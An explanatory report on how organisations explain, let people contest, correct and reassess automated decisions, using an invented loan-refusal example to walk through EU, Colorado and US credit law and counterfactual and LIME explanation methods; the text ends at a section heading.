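# Meaningful explanation, feedback and reassessment in accountable AI systems

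## The four tasks and the example used throughout

Banks, employers, schools and government agencies use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them, such as who gets a loan, who is interviewed for a job and who owes money to the welfare office. A typical system computes a prediction from recorded facts about a person and turns it into a yes or a no. Such a system is accountable when somebody has to answer for its decisions and when its errors have consequences, both for the people who run it and for the system itself. This gives the organisation four tasks: explain a decision to the person it concerns, give that person a way to challenge it, correct the system so that proven errors don't recur, and keep checking that the system still works.

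The affected person is the person the system makes a decision about. She is seldom the operator, the person at the keyboard, such as a loan officer. The developer builds the system, and the deployer uses it to make decisions. They may be different companies, and each can blame the other when something goes wrong.

### Answering to someone

Much of the writing on accountable algorithms borrows its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government, he described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens held that a sanction must be possible, even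 if nobody ever imposes one, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He also distinguished accountability from transparency, since an agency can publish everything it has without any particular forum examining it.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for software built on large language models, restates the accountability relation as five required elements: actor, forum, standards, process and implications. By that test, a lender cannot account for a decision just by showing every constant in its model.

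Bovens's forums are mostly institutions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, belong in the forum too. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) applied that idea to 43 real disputes, treating those who complained, sued or protested as the forum and the organisations they challenged as the actors. The challengers sometimes won outright. For example, UK students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had graded their A-levels, the exams that decide university entry. More often success was partial or reversible, and organisations denied the harm, restricted the ways to complain, or made a small concession and waited. Pi and colleagues looked for well-documented, high-impact cases, so their findings are a poor guide to what happens to an ordinary refused applicant,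 who probably has less leverage than a large group of students with national news coverage.

Bovens's definition leaves a gap for anyone running an AI system, because the consequences it describes fall on the actor. A minister can resign or a company can pay a fine while the software runs unchanged. The demand that errors change the system comes from another part of the same article, where Bovens sets out ways to judge an accountability arrangement. On what he calls the learning perspective, a good arrangement gives officials feedback about their own failures and a reason to act on it.

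### A lender, a model and a refusal

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay. The lender is invented and so are its numbers. The model works from three features, which are the measured facts that go in as input: monthly income, debt payments as a share of income, and the number of missed payments on record. To get the model, the developer trained it. That means collecting past loans whose outcome was already known and letting a program adjust the constants in a formula until its predictions fitted those outcomes as closely as possible. Here the formula is

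z = 1.0 + 0.5 × monthly income (thousand euros) − 0.05 × debt payments (% of income) − 0.8 × missed payments

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The second line converts the score z, which can take any value, into p, the predicted probability of repayment, which lies between 0 and 1. In this form, called logistic regression, adding 1 to z multiplies the odds of repayment by e, about 2.7. One missed payment lowers the score by 0.8, as much as earning 1,600 euros a month less would, and so multiplies the odds by 0.45.

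The lender turns the probability into a decision by applying a threshold. It approves applicants with p of at least 0.80, which is equivalent to odds of at least four to one, or z of at least 1.386.

An applicant earns 3,000 euros a month and spends 20% of it on debt payments. Her record shows one missed payment, which belongs to someone else with the same name. Her score is 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.70, which gives p = 0.67, or odds of about two to one. The lender refuses her.

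Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two senses in which a decision can be correct. A decision is "normatively correct" if it matches what the lender cares about, which is whether she would repay. Since nobody can know that in advance, the lender accepts some risk of error and aims for a decision that is "epistemically correct", meaning that it follows from the chosen threshold and the true probability of repayment given her true features. In practice the lender has only a model's estimate of that probability and whatever its files contain about her. Here the formula worked as its developer intended, but an input was false. When she objects, she is asking the lender to apply its own rule to the right facts, not to be lenient.

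The threshold is a choice about risk, and Freiesleben and colleagues call it an ethical one. Its meaning depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model is calibrated, about 67 out of 100 applicants who score 0.67 would repay. If only 70% of applicants who score 0.80 repay, three in ten loans at that threshold go bad, when the lender had accepted two in ten. Calibration applies to groups, so even with a perfectly calibrated model, the lender would still reject the 67 in every 100 applicants scoring 0.67 who would have repaid. Those rejections result from the threshold, not from a malfunction. A calibration check would also have missed the applicant's problem, because 0.67 may be right for people with her income, her debts and one missed payment, but she is not one of those people.

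With slightly different choices in training, the developer could have ended up with another model that is just as good overall but approves some of the people this formula turns down. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when equally good models give the same person different outcomes. Any model can also become less accurate through drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to outcomes.

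### What each task needs from the one before

The applicant's case can go through all four tasks, and each task depends on something people had to produce in the previous one.

She first needs a meaningful explanation, which is a true and intelligible account of how the lender reached its decision that lets her challenge it. Two forms are common. A feature attribution divides the model's output among its inputs, showing how much each raised or lowered it relative to a baseline, such as an average applicant. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different in the input for the outcome to change. Either can have perfect fidelity, meaning that it matches what the model computed, and still rely on a false record that she missed a payment. To challenge the decision, she therefore needs to know which recorded facts the lender used, how they counted and whom to contact. In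 some places, the law entitles her to part of this information.

With those, she can dispute the record. A reviewer finds the other person with her name and overturns the refusal. That resolves her case, but the lender should still act on what the review found about the cause. If the lender matches payment histories to applicants by name alone, the same error will affect other applicants.

Correction starts from that finding. Sometimes it requires an update, which is any change to a deployed model, from an adjusted constant to full retraining. Here, the lender may be able to keep the formula as it is and repair the way it matches records. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) calls for remedies that fix "both outcomes and rules", though a change to the rules is harder to get than a changed outcome.

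The next task is reassessment, the repeated evaluation of a system already in use, either on a schedule or after a trigger. The people who carry it out need to know what changed, when it changed, and which errors the change was supposed to stop. Without those records, they cannot tell whether errors fell because of the change or by chance. *Accountability Capture* (2025) makes the general point that, under Bovens's model, any record-keeping can support accountability if the records help the actor give its account to a forum. Reassessment may also lead to a new model, for which the old explanations may no longer be true.

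In Australia's Robodebt scheme, successful challenges did not lead the Department of Human Services to change its method. The department calculated welfare recipients' debts by averaging their income, which requires no machine learning. Many people successfully challenged their debts before a tribunal. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, a royal commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that the debt notices were accurate, because they relied on averaging. In 114 others the tribunal accepted the method, though the commissioner found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law. The department did not appeal the key 2017 rulings, but rejected their reasoning and kept averaging. The practice ended in November 2019, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.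 The following year, after a class action, the government reduced the debts to zero.

Hundreds of successful challenges therefore left the method unchanged for three years. Pi and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their 43 disputes and advise challengers to treat implementation as a separate stage that needs continued pressure after they win.

### Three purposes of an explanation

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, split the instruction to "explain the decision" into three, according to the explanation's purpose.

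An explanation can serve to justify the use of the model as a whole. The evidence then covers the model's track record, its fairness, and whether the organisation should be making such decisions by algorithm. Experts produce this evidence, and the public relies on them much as it does in science. The developer and the deployer bear the burden of proof.

Recourse is what a person can change about their own situation to get a different decision next time. It is forward-looking and cooperative, since both sides accept the refusal as sound and the applicant wants to know how to do better. Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong and that the decision-maker should revoke it. This is backward-looking and adversarial. The applicant has to find the error herself, and the lender may have reasons not to help her.

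The lender in the example could do the first two tasks well and still fail the applicant. It could prove that its model is accurate and well calibrated, but that would not help her. It could advise her to earn more or pay down her debts, and she might spend a year making up for a missed payment that was a stranger's. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio looks too high, perhaps through a clerical error or out-of-date records. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio. Huang and Grote conclude that it is better to show her the file and ask whether it is right.

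The UK data protection regulator's guidance, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, divides explanations a little differently, into six types, and lists what each is good for. A "rationale explanation", which gives the reasons behind an outcome in plain language, is meant to help people both challenge a decision and change their behaviour. Huang and Grote give grounds for doubting that one counterfactual can do both. Advice about the future has to concern things a person can change, such as savings, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns things she cannot, such as age or race. The applicant's case supports their doubt in a different way. "You would have got the loan without the missed payment" is nearly useless as advice, because nobody can go back and pay on time, but it is exactly what she needs as a ground for complaint. The ICO's "data explanation", an account of which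 data went into the decision and where they came from, would serve her just as well.

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes contesting more broadly, as a way for people to demand justifications (reasons why a decision was right) as well as factual explanations of how it was made. On that view, the applicant could also ask why one missed payment should mean losing 0.8 points. Huang and Grote would class her question as one of justification. They also assume, for simplicity, that the machine decides alone. They admit that contesting is harder when a human has the final say, because the applicant then has to understand what the human did with the prediction. Their narrower definition is practical because a reviewer can act on it case by case, but someone who objects to the rule itself, rather than its application, needs somewhere else to take the objection.

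### Two senses of "feedback loop"

When managers say they want a feedback loop, they usually mean that reports of errors should reach somebody who repairs the cause, which is Bovens's learning perspective. Feedback in this sense is information about errors or outcomes that returns to the people who run the system or to its training data. Robodebt had plenty of this feedback that nobody used.

In machine-learning research, "feedback loop" usually refers to a problem in which a system's outputs influence the data later used to train or judge it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops by the part of the process that the decision affects, and includes several examples from lending. A lender that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky makes them more likely to default, which then seems to confirm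 the prediction. A lender also has repayment data only for the people it lent to.

The labels "positive" and "negative" make the confusion worse. In systems theory, a positive loop amplifies its input and a negative one dampens it, so engineers often want the negative kind. Other writers use the words to mean good and bad. Not every loop does harm. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a content recommendation system's feedback loop gradually removed an initial error in how the system measured one group's interests.

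The loop in lending is worse for the applicant. Because the lender refused her, she will never repay or default on its loan, so the developer will have no outcome for her when training the next model. The lender could refuse a thousand people by the same mistake, and the repayment figures on its approved loans would look no worse. Unless someone checks the records, the lender will learn of the error only if she complains.

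## What the affected person must be told

How much a lender has to tell a refused applicant depends on where she lives. In the European Union, the duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the leading judgment on what the duty requires is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In the United States, a federal regulation already requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and Colorado and California have added rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. The applicant would get some information under each of these laws, but under some of them the lender's first letter would not tell her what she most needs to know, which is that her file contains a missed payment.

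### A phone contract for €10 a month

The European case began with a woman, called CK in the judgment, who wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses people's credit, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the rating. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

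The company had told CK her score, and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not work out from this how the company had arrived at its prediction. The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then challenged the city's decision in the Vienna Administrative Court.

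That court noticed a contradiction, which was a more serious problem than vagueness. According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, but the profiling behind the refusal had led to the conclusion that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The company seemed to have explained a different result from the one that led to the refusal.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed four items as the minimum:

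- the personal data about CK that the company had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which the company gave different data the same value.

The intervals matter when a company scores people in bands. If everyone between 30 and 39 gets the same number of points for age, CK needs to know where the bands begin and end to see whether the company put her in the right one. The company was also to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answers.

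For the lender in the running example, the four items would fit on half a page. The data are the applicant's income, her debt payments and one missed payment. The formula has two lines. The values are +1.5 for income, −1.0 for debt payments and −0.8 for the missed payment. There are no intervals, because the formula uses each number as it stands. Anyone with a calculator could reproduce the score of 0.70, but the applicant could spot the error without doing the calculation, because the list of data would show her a missed payment that isn't hers.

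### What the Court required

The Vienna court sent its questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg in February 2022. The Court answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK won in Austria.

The questions concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The Court of Justice found that translations of the regulation differ on the word "meaningful". The Dutch word means useful and the Romanian one means relevant, while the English and German words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both relevant and intelligible.

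Article 22(3) gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions, and the Court reasoned that nobody can do so properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. It therefore read Article 15(1)(h) as a "genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it gave. This settled a doubt that arose because the regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in recital 71 of its preamble, not in Article 15 or Article 22.

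The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the affected person's data in a way that lets her understand which of her personal data went into the decision. It has this duty even if its system is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court therefore rejected part of the expert's approach. A lender may still provide its formula, but it must also explain the formula.

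The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and what the applicant in the running example would learn from one depends on which variation the lender picks. Without the missed payment, her score would have been 1.50 and her predicted probability of repayment 0.82, enough for approval. The lender would also have approved her if her income had been 4,400 euros a month, or if her debt payments had taken 6% of her income. All three statements are true, but only the first points to the mistake. The Court referred to variation in the data "taken into account", which fits an explanation covering all three features better than an explanation covering one. But it left the Vienna court to judge what would be transparent enough, so the point remains arguable.

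The word "actually" gives her more protection, because a explanation of some other calculation, however clear, would not meet the duty. If the Vienna court confirmed that the result Dun & Bradstreet gave CK differed from the profiling behind the refusal, the company had to explain why.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the explanation must let CK verify that her data were correct. The Court of Justice answered that a different part of Article 15 covers this, the general right of access to one's own data, which exists so that people can check that the data are correct and the processing lawful. The applicant should therefore ask for both an explanation of the decision and a copy of the data the lender holds about her. If she asks only for the explanation, she might receive an accurate account of how the lender treats missed payments in general without learning that it has recorded one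 against her.

#### Trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied access to personal data whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, because EU law requires the competing interests to be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see.

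The list of other people's scores that CK was to receive would also have to go to a judge, who could examine it and pass on all, part or none of it to CK. This takes the decision away from the company, which has an interest in secrecy. But the process is slow, and few people will pursue a case for years over a phone contract, so the company's first answer will often be the only one people get.

### When the European right applies

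The right to an explanation is linked to Article 22, which restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

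The word "solely" leaves a loophole when one company calculates a score and another uses it to make a decision. A credit agency can argue that it only calculated a number and decided nothing, while the bank or phone operator can argue that it made the decision but knows nothing about the calculation. The affected person would then get an explanation from neither. In its December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score automatically is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency then has to answer for the score. The Court had suspended CK's case to wait for that judgment, but the Vienna court did not withdraw its questions afterward, because the judgment had not settled what the explanation must contain.

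Under SCHUFA, the right to an explanation depends largely on how much the lender relies on the score. If the lender in the example refused everyone whom an outside agency scored below 0.80, the agency would owe the applicant an explanation even if a loan officer signed the letter. If the officer studied each file and often departed from the score, Article 22 might not apply, and the applicant's right to an explanation would be much less certain, though she could still ask for her data.

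Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed wording that would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

The EU's AI Act covers more of the decisions that humans make with the help of an AI system than Article 22 of the GDPR does. Under Article 86 of the Act, a person can ask the deployer to explain a decision based on output from certain high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are on the high-risk list. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it matters most for decisions outside Article 22, such as those in which a loan officer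 weighs the model's output rather than simply accepting it.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until December 2027. On one reading, the right already exists because Article 86 itself was not postponed. On the other, it has no practical effect until the classification rules apply, because no system counts as high-risk under them yet. A lender that already answers GDPR requests to the standard set in CK's case has little reason to wait for this to be settled, since Article 86 would require it to add little beyond an account of what its staff did with the score.

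### Colorado's account within thirty days

The most detailed new duty in the United States comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed in May 2026. It replaced a broader 2024 act that never took effect. As the law firm Jones Walker explained in *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), legislators dropped the earlier act's annual impact assessments, risk management programme and duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. The remaining duties focus more on individual decisions.

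The new act covers decisions in lending, employment, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. It applies when an automated system's output materially influences the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A company cannot avoid the act just by having a person make the decision, whereas an Article 22 claim can fail for that reason. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), under the state's implementing rules an output may count if the decision-maker reviewed it or if someone used it to narrow down the information considered.

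Before using the system, the deployer must give clear notice of its use. A prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has thirty days to send the affected person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it, an explanation of their rights, and a simple way to ask for more information. If the person asks, the deployer must provide the system's name, version number and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data used, to the extent that the developer has supplied that information. The person can also ask how to obtain and correct their data, and can request a human review. The standard for that review is part of the process for challenging a decision.

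Suppose the lender wrote to the applicant: "We refused your application. A statistical model estimated how likely you were to repay, and we refuse applicants below a fixed threshold." This letter arguably satisfies the wording of the act, but it doesn't mention the missed payment. If she asked for more detail, she might learn that the lender used "payment history" from a credit agency. She would see the false entry only if she asked for the data itself.

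The attorney general's rules could close this gap. The proposal of August 2026 would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome "with specificity", according to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026). A deployer that could not explain those reasons accurately would have been in breach. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and legal commentators disagree about whether it kept the requirement. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the department removed the stand-alone duty to give principal reasons but left the phrase in several examples. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) still lists principal reasons among the things a notice must contain, along with any score used and the data underlying it. Under that second reading, the lender would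 have to disclose the missed payment in its first letter to the applicant.

The Colorado Department of Law adopted final rules in November, and deployers will have to work out from the adopted text what they must tell the affected person. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, the rules also cover automated decisions about existing loans, so a borrower may be owed an explanation long after the lender approved her loan.

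Unlike the Court of Justice's approach, the Colorado General Assembly's act lets a deployer withhold a trade secret on its own judgement, provided it tells the affected person that it has withheld something. No judge or authority automatically reviews the withheld information.

She also cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company sixty days to fix the violation, though he can skip that step for knowing or repeated violations. He has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies cannot rely on such a statement because it doesn't bind future enforcement. A refused applicant would worry that he will keep to it, since one unhelpful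 letter is unlikely to count as egregious. CK, who had to go to court even to get a final ruling enforced, would have had no claim of her own under this act.

Enforcement may also start late because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the act in federal court. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The duties still begin on 1 January 2027.

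### Reasons for refusing credit

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, required American lenders to give reasons for refusals long before Colorado legislated. A creditor must give a refused applicant specific, principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough. The rule has no exemption for complicated models. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can get a free copy from that agency and dispute errors with it.

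For the applicant in the example, this older law may be the most useful. If the lender treats the missed payment as a principal reason, it must say so in its letter, and she can see at once that something is wrong. She might still not learn that a model made the prediction, but Colorado's act requires the lender to tell her that. A good notice would state both the reason and the model's role.

The Colorado General Assembly allowed creditors to send only the federal notice, provided it also contains everything Colorado requires. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that financial firms still warned of duplicate or conflicting requirements at the October hearing on the draft rules, while consumer advocates cautioned against changes that could weaken people's protection.

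California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's consumer privacy act, take effect on the same day as Colorado's. They require notice before use and access to information about the logic of a decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that many systems may fall outside the rules because the privacy act covers only certain businesses. The rules also cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, a narrower test than Colorado's. They will often add little for a refused borrower, since the privacy act exempts much of the data that lenders hold under federal financial privacy law.

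### The dispute over a right to an explanation

These laws assume that people have some claim to an explanation, which philosophers dispute. In the best-known defence, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) grounds the right in what she calls informed self-advocacy. Institutions make decisions that shape people's lives, so people need to be able to look after their own interests in dealing with them. To do that, they need to know how the rules work, so that they can plan, and how the rules were applied to them, so that they can object. Huang and Grote note that Vredenburgh treats the ability to contest decisions as central to self-advocacy. Some legal scholars instead derive the right to an explanation from the right to contest, and the Court of Justice reasoned similarly in CK's case.

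Other philosophers accept the right but doubt that self-advocacy alone can support it. Critics who reject the right or want to narrow it complain mainly about fairness between humans and machines, cost, and comprehension.

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) raised the worry that demanding more transparency from machines than from people is a double standard, since human decision-makers are opaque too. A loan officer may not know why an application struck her as risky, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that moved her. According to Huang and Grote, Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) develop this into the objection that a right to explanation would require institutions to be far more transparent than is now the norm in service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice, so the right must be either thoroughly revised or refused.

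The law partly answers the complaint that models are held to a higher standard than people. Regulation B applies to a loan officer's judgement as well as to a model's score, so a lender has to give specific reasons either way. The Court of Justice does not require companies to disclose the full algorithm, which is well short of the total transparency that critics fear. The complaint has more force against the GDPR, because Article 15(1)(h) offers little to someone refused on a loan officer's hunch, but that could equally be an argument for giving her reasons too. There is also a practical reason to ask more of a model. A lender applies the same formula to everyone, so one unexplained mistake can affect thousands of people.

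Defenders can respond to concerns about cost by pointing out that a counterfactual takes little computation, works for any type of model and doesn't require anyone to look inside it. Huang and Grote concede that this answers only some of the institutional objection. The lender also has to pay for staff to answer letters and for records of which data and model version it used, which together cost more than the computing. These expenses are very small for a formula with three features, but could be large for a purchased system with hundreds of inputs. Without those records, though, a lender would struggle to investigate any complaint.

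The objection about comprehension is the hardest to dismiss. Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that interpreting an explanation of an algorithm correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which most people don't have. Taylor adds that such explanations may miss the context or fail to identify what made the difference. Counterfactuals handle these problems better than most alternatives. Children learn to reason about how the past might have gone differently between the ages of five and twelve, and under certain conditions a counterfactual does identify what made the difference. Huang and Grote still doubt that counterfactuals give people enough to contest a decision, because the information they need is often too complex or is something a counterfactual cannot provide. They would rather show the affected person the file.

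The applicant needs no statistics to recognise that a missed payment isn't hers. To argue that 0.8 points is too much to take off for one missed payment, she would need to know how people with one missed payment repay, and would probably need an expert's help. Her case suggests that the three objections do little to weaken the argument for telling people the recorded facts and how they counted. The argument for explaining the whole model to everyone is weaker, and a regulator, a court or a consumer organisation may make better use of that information than she can.

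### A checklist for the refused applicant

The table lists these duties as they apply to the applicant. No single law requires every item, and American lenders in particular may have to tell her less. If a lender includes every item in its first letter, she doesn't have to make a series of requests, and she has a fair chance of spotting the stranger's missed payment the day the letter arrives.

| What to tell her | In her case | Where the duty comes from |
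|---|---|---|
| The decision and the model's part in it | The lender refused the loan because a model put her probability of repayment at 67%, below its threshold of 80%. The letter also says whether anyone reviewed the result. | GDPR; Colorado; AI Act, Article 86 |
| The recorded facts, with their values | Income of 3,000 euros a month, debt payments of 20% of income, one missed payment | GDPR, including the right to a copy of her data |
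| Where each fact came from | The agency or creditor that reported the missed payment, and the fact that the lender matched the record by name | GDPR; Colorado on request; US credit law for the agency's name |
| The main reason | The missed payment | US credit law; GDPR in substance |
| What would have changed the result | Approval with no missed payment (82%), and also with an income of 4,400 euros or debt payments of 6% | GDPR, as one acceptable form of explanation |
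| Which model the lender used | Name, version and developer | Colorado on request |
| Anything the lender has held back | Nothing here. Otherwise, the fact that it has withheld a trade secret and who can examine it | GDPR, through an authority or court; Colorado, by notice to her |
| What she can do next | How to correct the record, whom to contact, and how to contest the refusal | GDPR; Colorado |

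## Producing an explanation and checking that it is true

A good letter to the applicant includes the main reason for the refusal and what would have changed the result, and the lender has to compute both. For the lender's three-feature formula, this takes a minute with a calculator. But many lenders use models whose constants nobody can read as reasons, such as neural networks or gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. To explain these models' decisions, developers need a separate method, which usually runs the model many times on altered inputs and summarises how the output changes. Different methods are designed to answer different questions, so an honest lender can produce several true explanations of one refusal, each with a different main reason.

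### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treated the counterfactual as a search problem. This reverses training, because the program holds the model's constants fixed and adjusts a copy of the applicant's data until the model gives the result she wanted. The search minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

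Here x is her actual data, x′ the altered copy, f the model, y′ the output she wanted and d the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and the second penalises changes to her actual data. The program raises λ step by step until the model's output for the altered data is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck, the program repeats it from several random starting points, and the different results can serve as several explanations.

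The distance needs a common scale, since a thousand euros and one missed payment aren't directly comparable. Wachter and colleagues divided each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far a typical applicant is from the middle value:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Adding up absolute changes favours solutions in which only one or two features change, and those are easier to read.

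The applicant's score of 0.70 is 0.686 short of the threshold. Removing the missed payment would close the gap. So would either of the other two changes already mentioned, whose more exact values are an income of 4,373 euros and debt payments of 6.2% (6.3% falls just short). The lender would also approve her with an income of 3,700 euros and debt payments of 13%, or with many other combinations. The search returns the closest one, so the explanation she receives depends on the scale used to measure distance.

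Suppose the MAD is 800 euros for income and 7 percentage points for debt payments. The income change then has a distance of 1.7 and the debt change 2.0. If more than half of all applicants have no missed payments, the median and the MAD for missed payments are both 0, and dividing by the MAD makes any change infinitely distant. Developers acting honestly can replace that zero with different values. If they use 1, removing the missed payment becomes the nearest change, at a distance of 1. If they use 0.1, its distance is 10, and the letter will mention income instead.

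If the letter gives only the income figure, she won't see the false record. Wachter and colleagues saw that a single counterfactual can be too narrow and suggested giving several different ones. That helps, but someone looking for discrimination may need very many. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but would have got an interview as a white man. Ruling out discrimination means checking every combination of features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

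A counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged does not prove that the feature had no effect on the prediction. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some counterfactuals for black students changed their race, while those for white students did not, although the same network scored both groups. A white student reading her counterfactual could easily have concluded that race had not affected her predicted grade.

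The altered data must also describe a person who could exist. The mathematics used to alter the data is much the same as that used to produce adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. The resulting images are close to real ones but not realistic. Altered credit data can be impossible too. For instance, utilisation is the balance on a credit line divided by its limit, so nobody can lower it while both stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, therefore treat utilisation, balance and limit as one block and change them together.

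### A straight line near the applicant

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a complicated model by a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model that a developer can run. The program generates many variants of the applicant's data, runs the model on each and gives more weight to the variants closest to her. It then fits a short linear formula g to the weighted results, by minimising

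Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is a variant of her data, not the score. D is its distance from her real data, σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and Ω penalises complexity, for example by limiting the number of features in g.

In a very narrow neighbourhood around the applicant, LIME would estimate that each extra 1,000 euros of income adds 0.111 to her probability of repayment, each extra percentage point of debt payments subtracts 0.011, and each missed payment subtracts 0.177. These numbers show a layperson the direction and rough size of each feature's effect. The applicant can't safely use them to plan, because the model's probability curve flattens as it rises while LIME's line stays straight. If she followed the line, she would expect to reach 0.80 with an income of about 4,190 euros. The model's prediction at that income is 0.785, so the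 lender would refuse her again.

Developers may get more from LIME than applicants do. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on texts it hadn't seen. LIME revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not. For one message, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism group.

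The main weakness is that someone has to choose σ, and a person who receives only the weights cannot tell how wide the neighbourhood was or how well the line fitted. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no line that fits if the model curves sharply even close to the applicant, and suggested measuring the fit on the sampled variants and showing it to the user. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes the method as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

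### Dividing the score among the features

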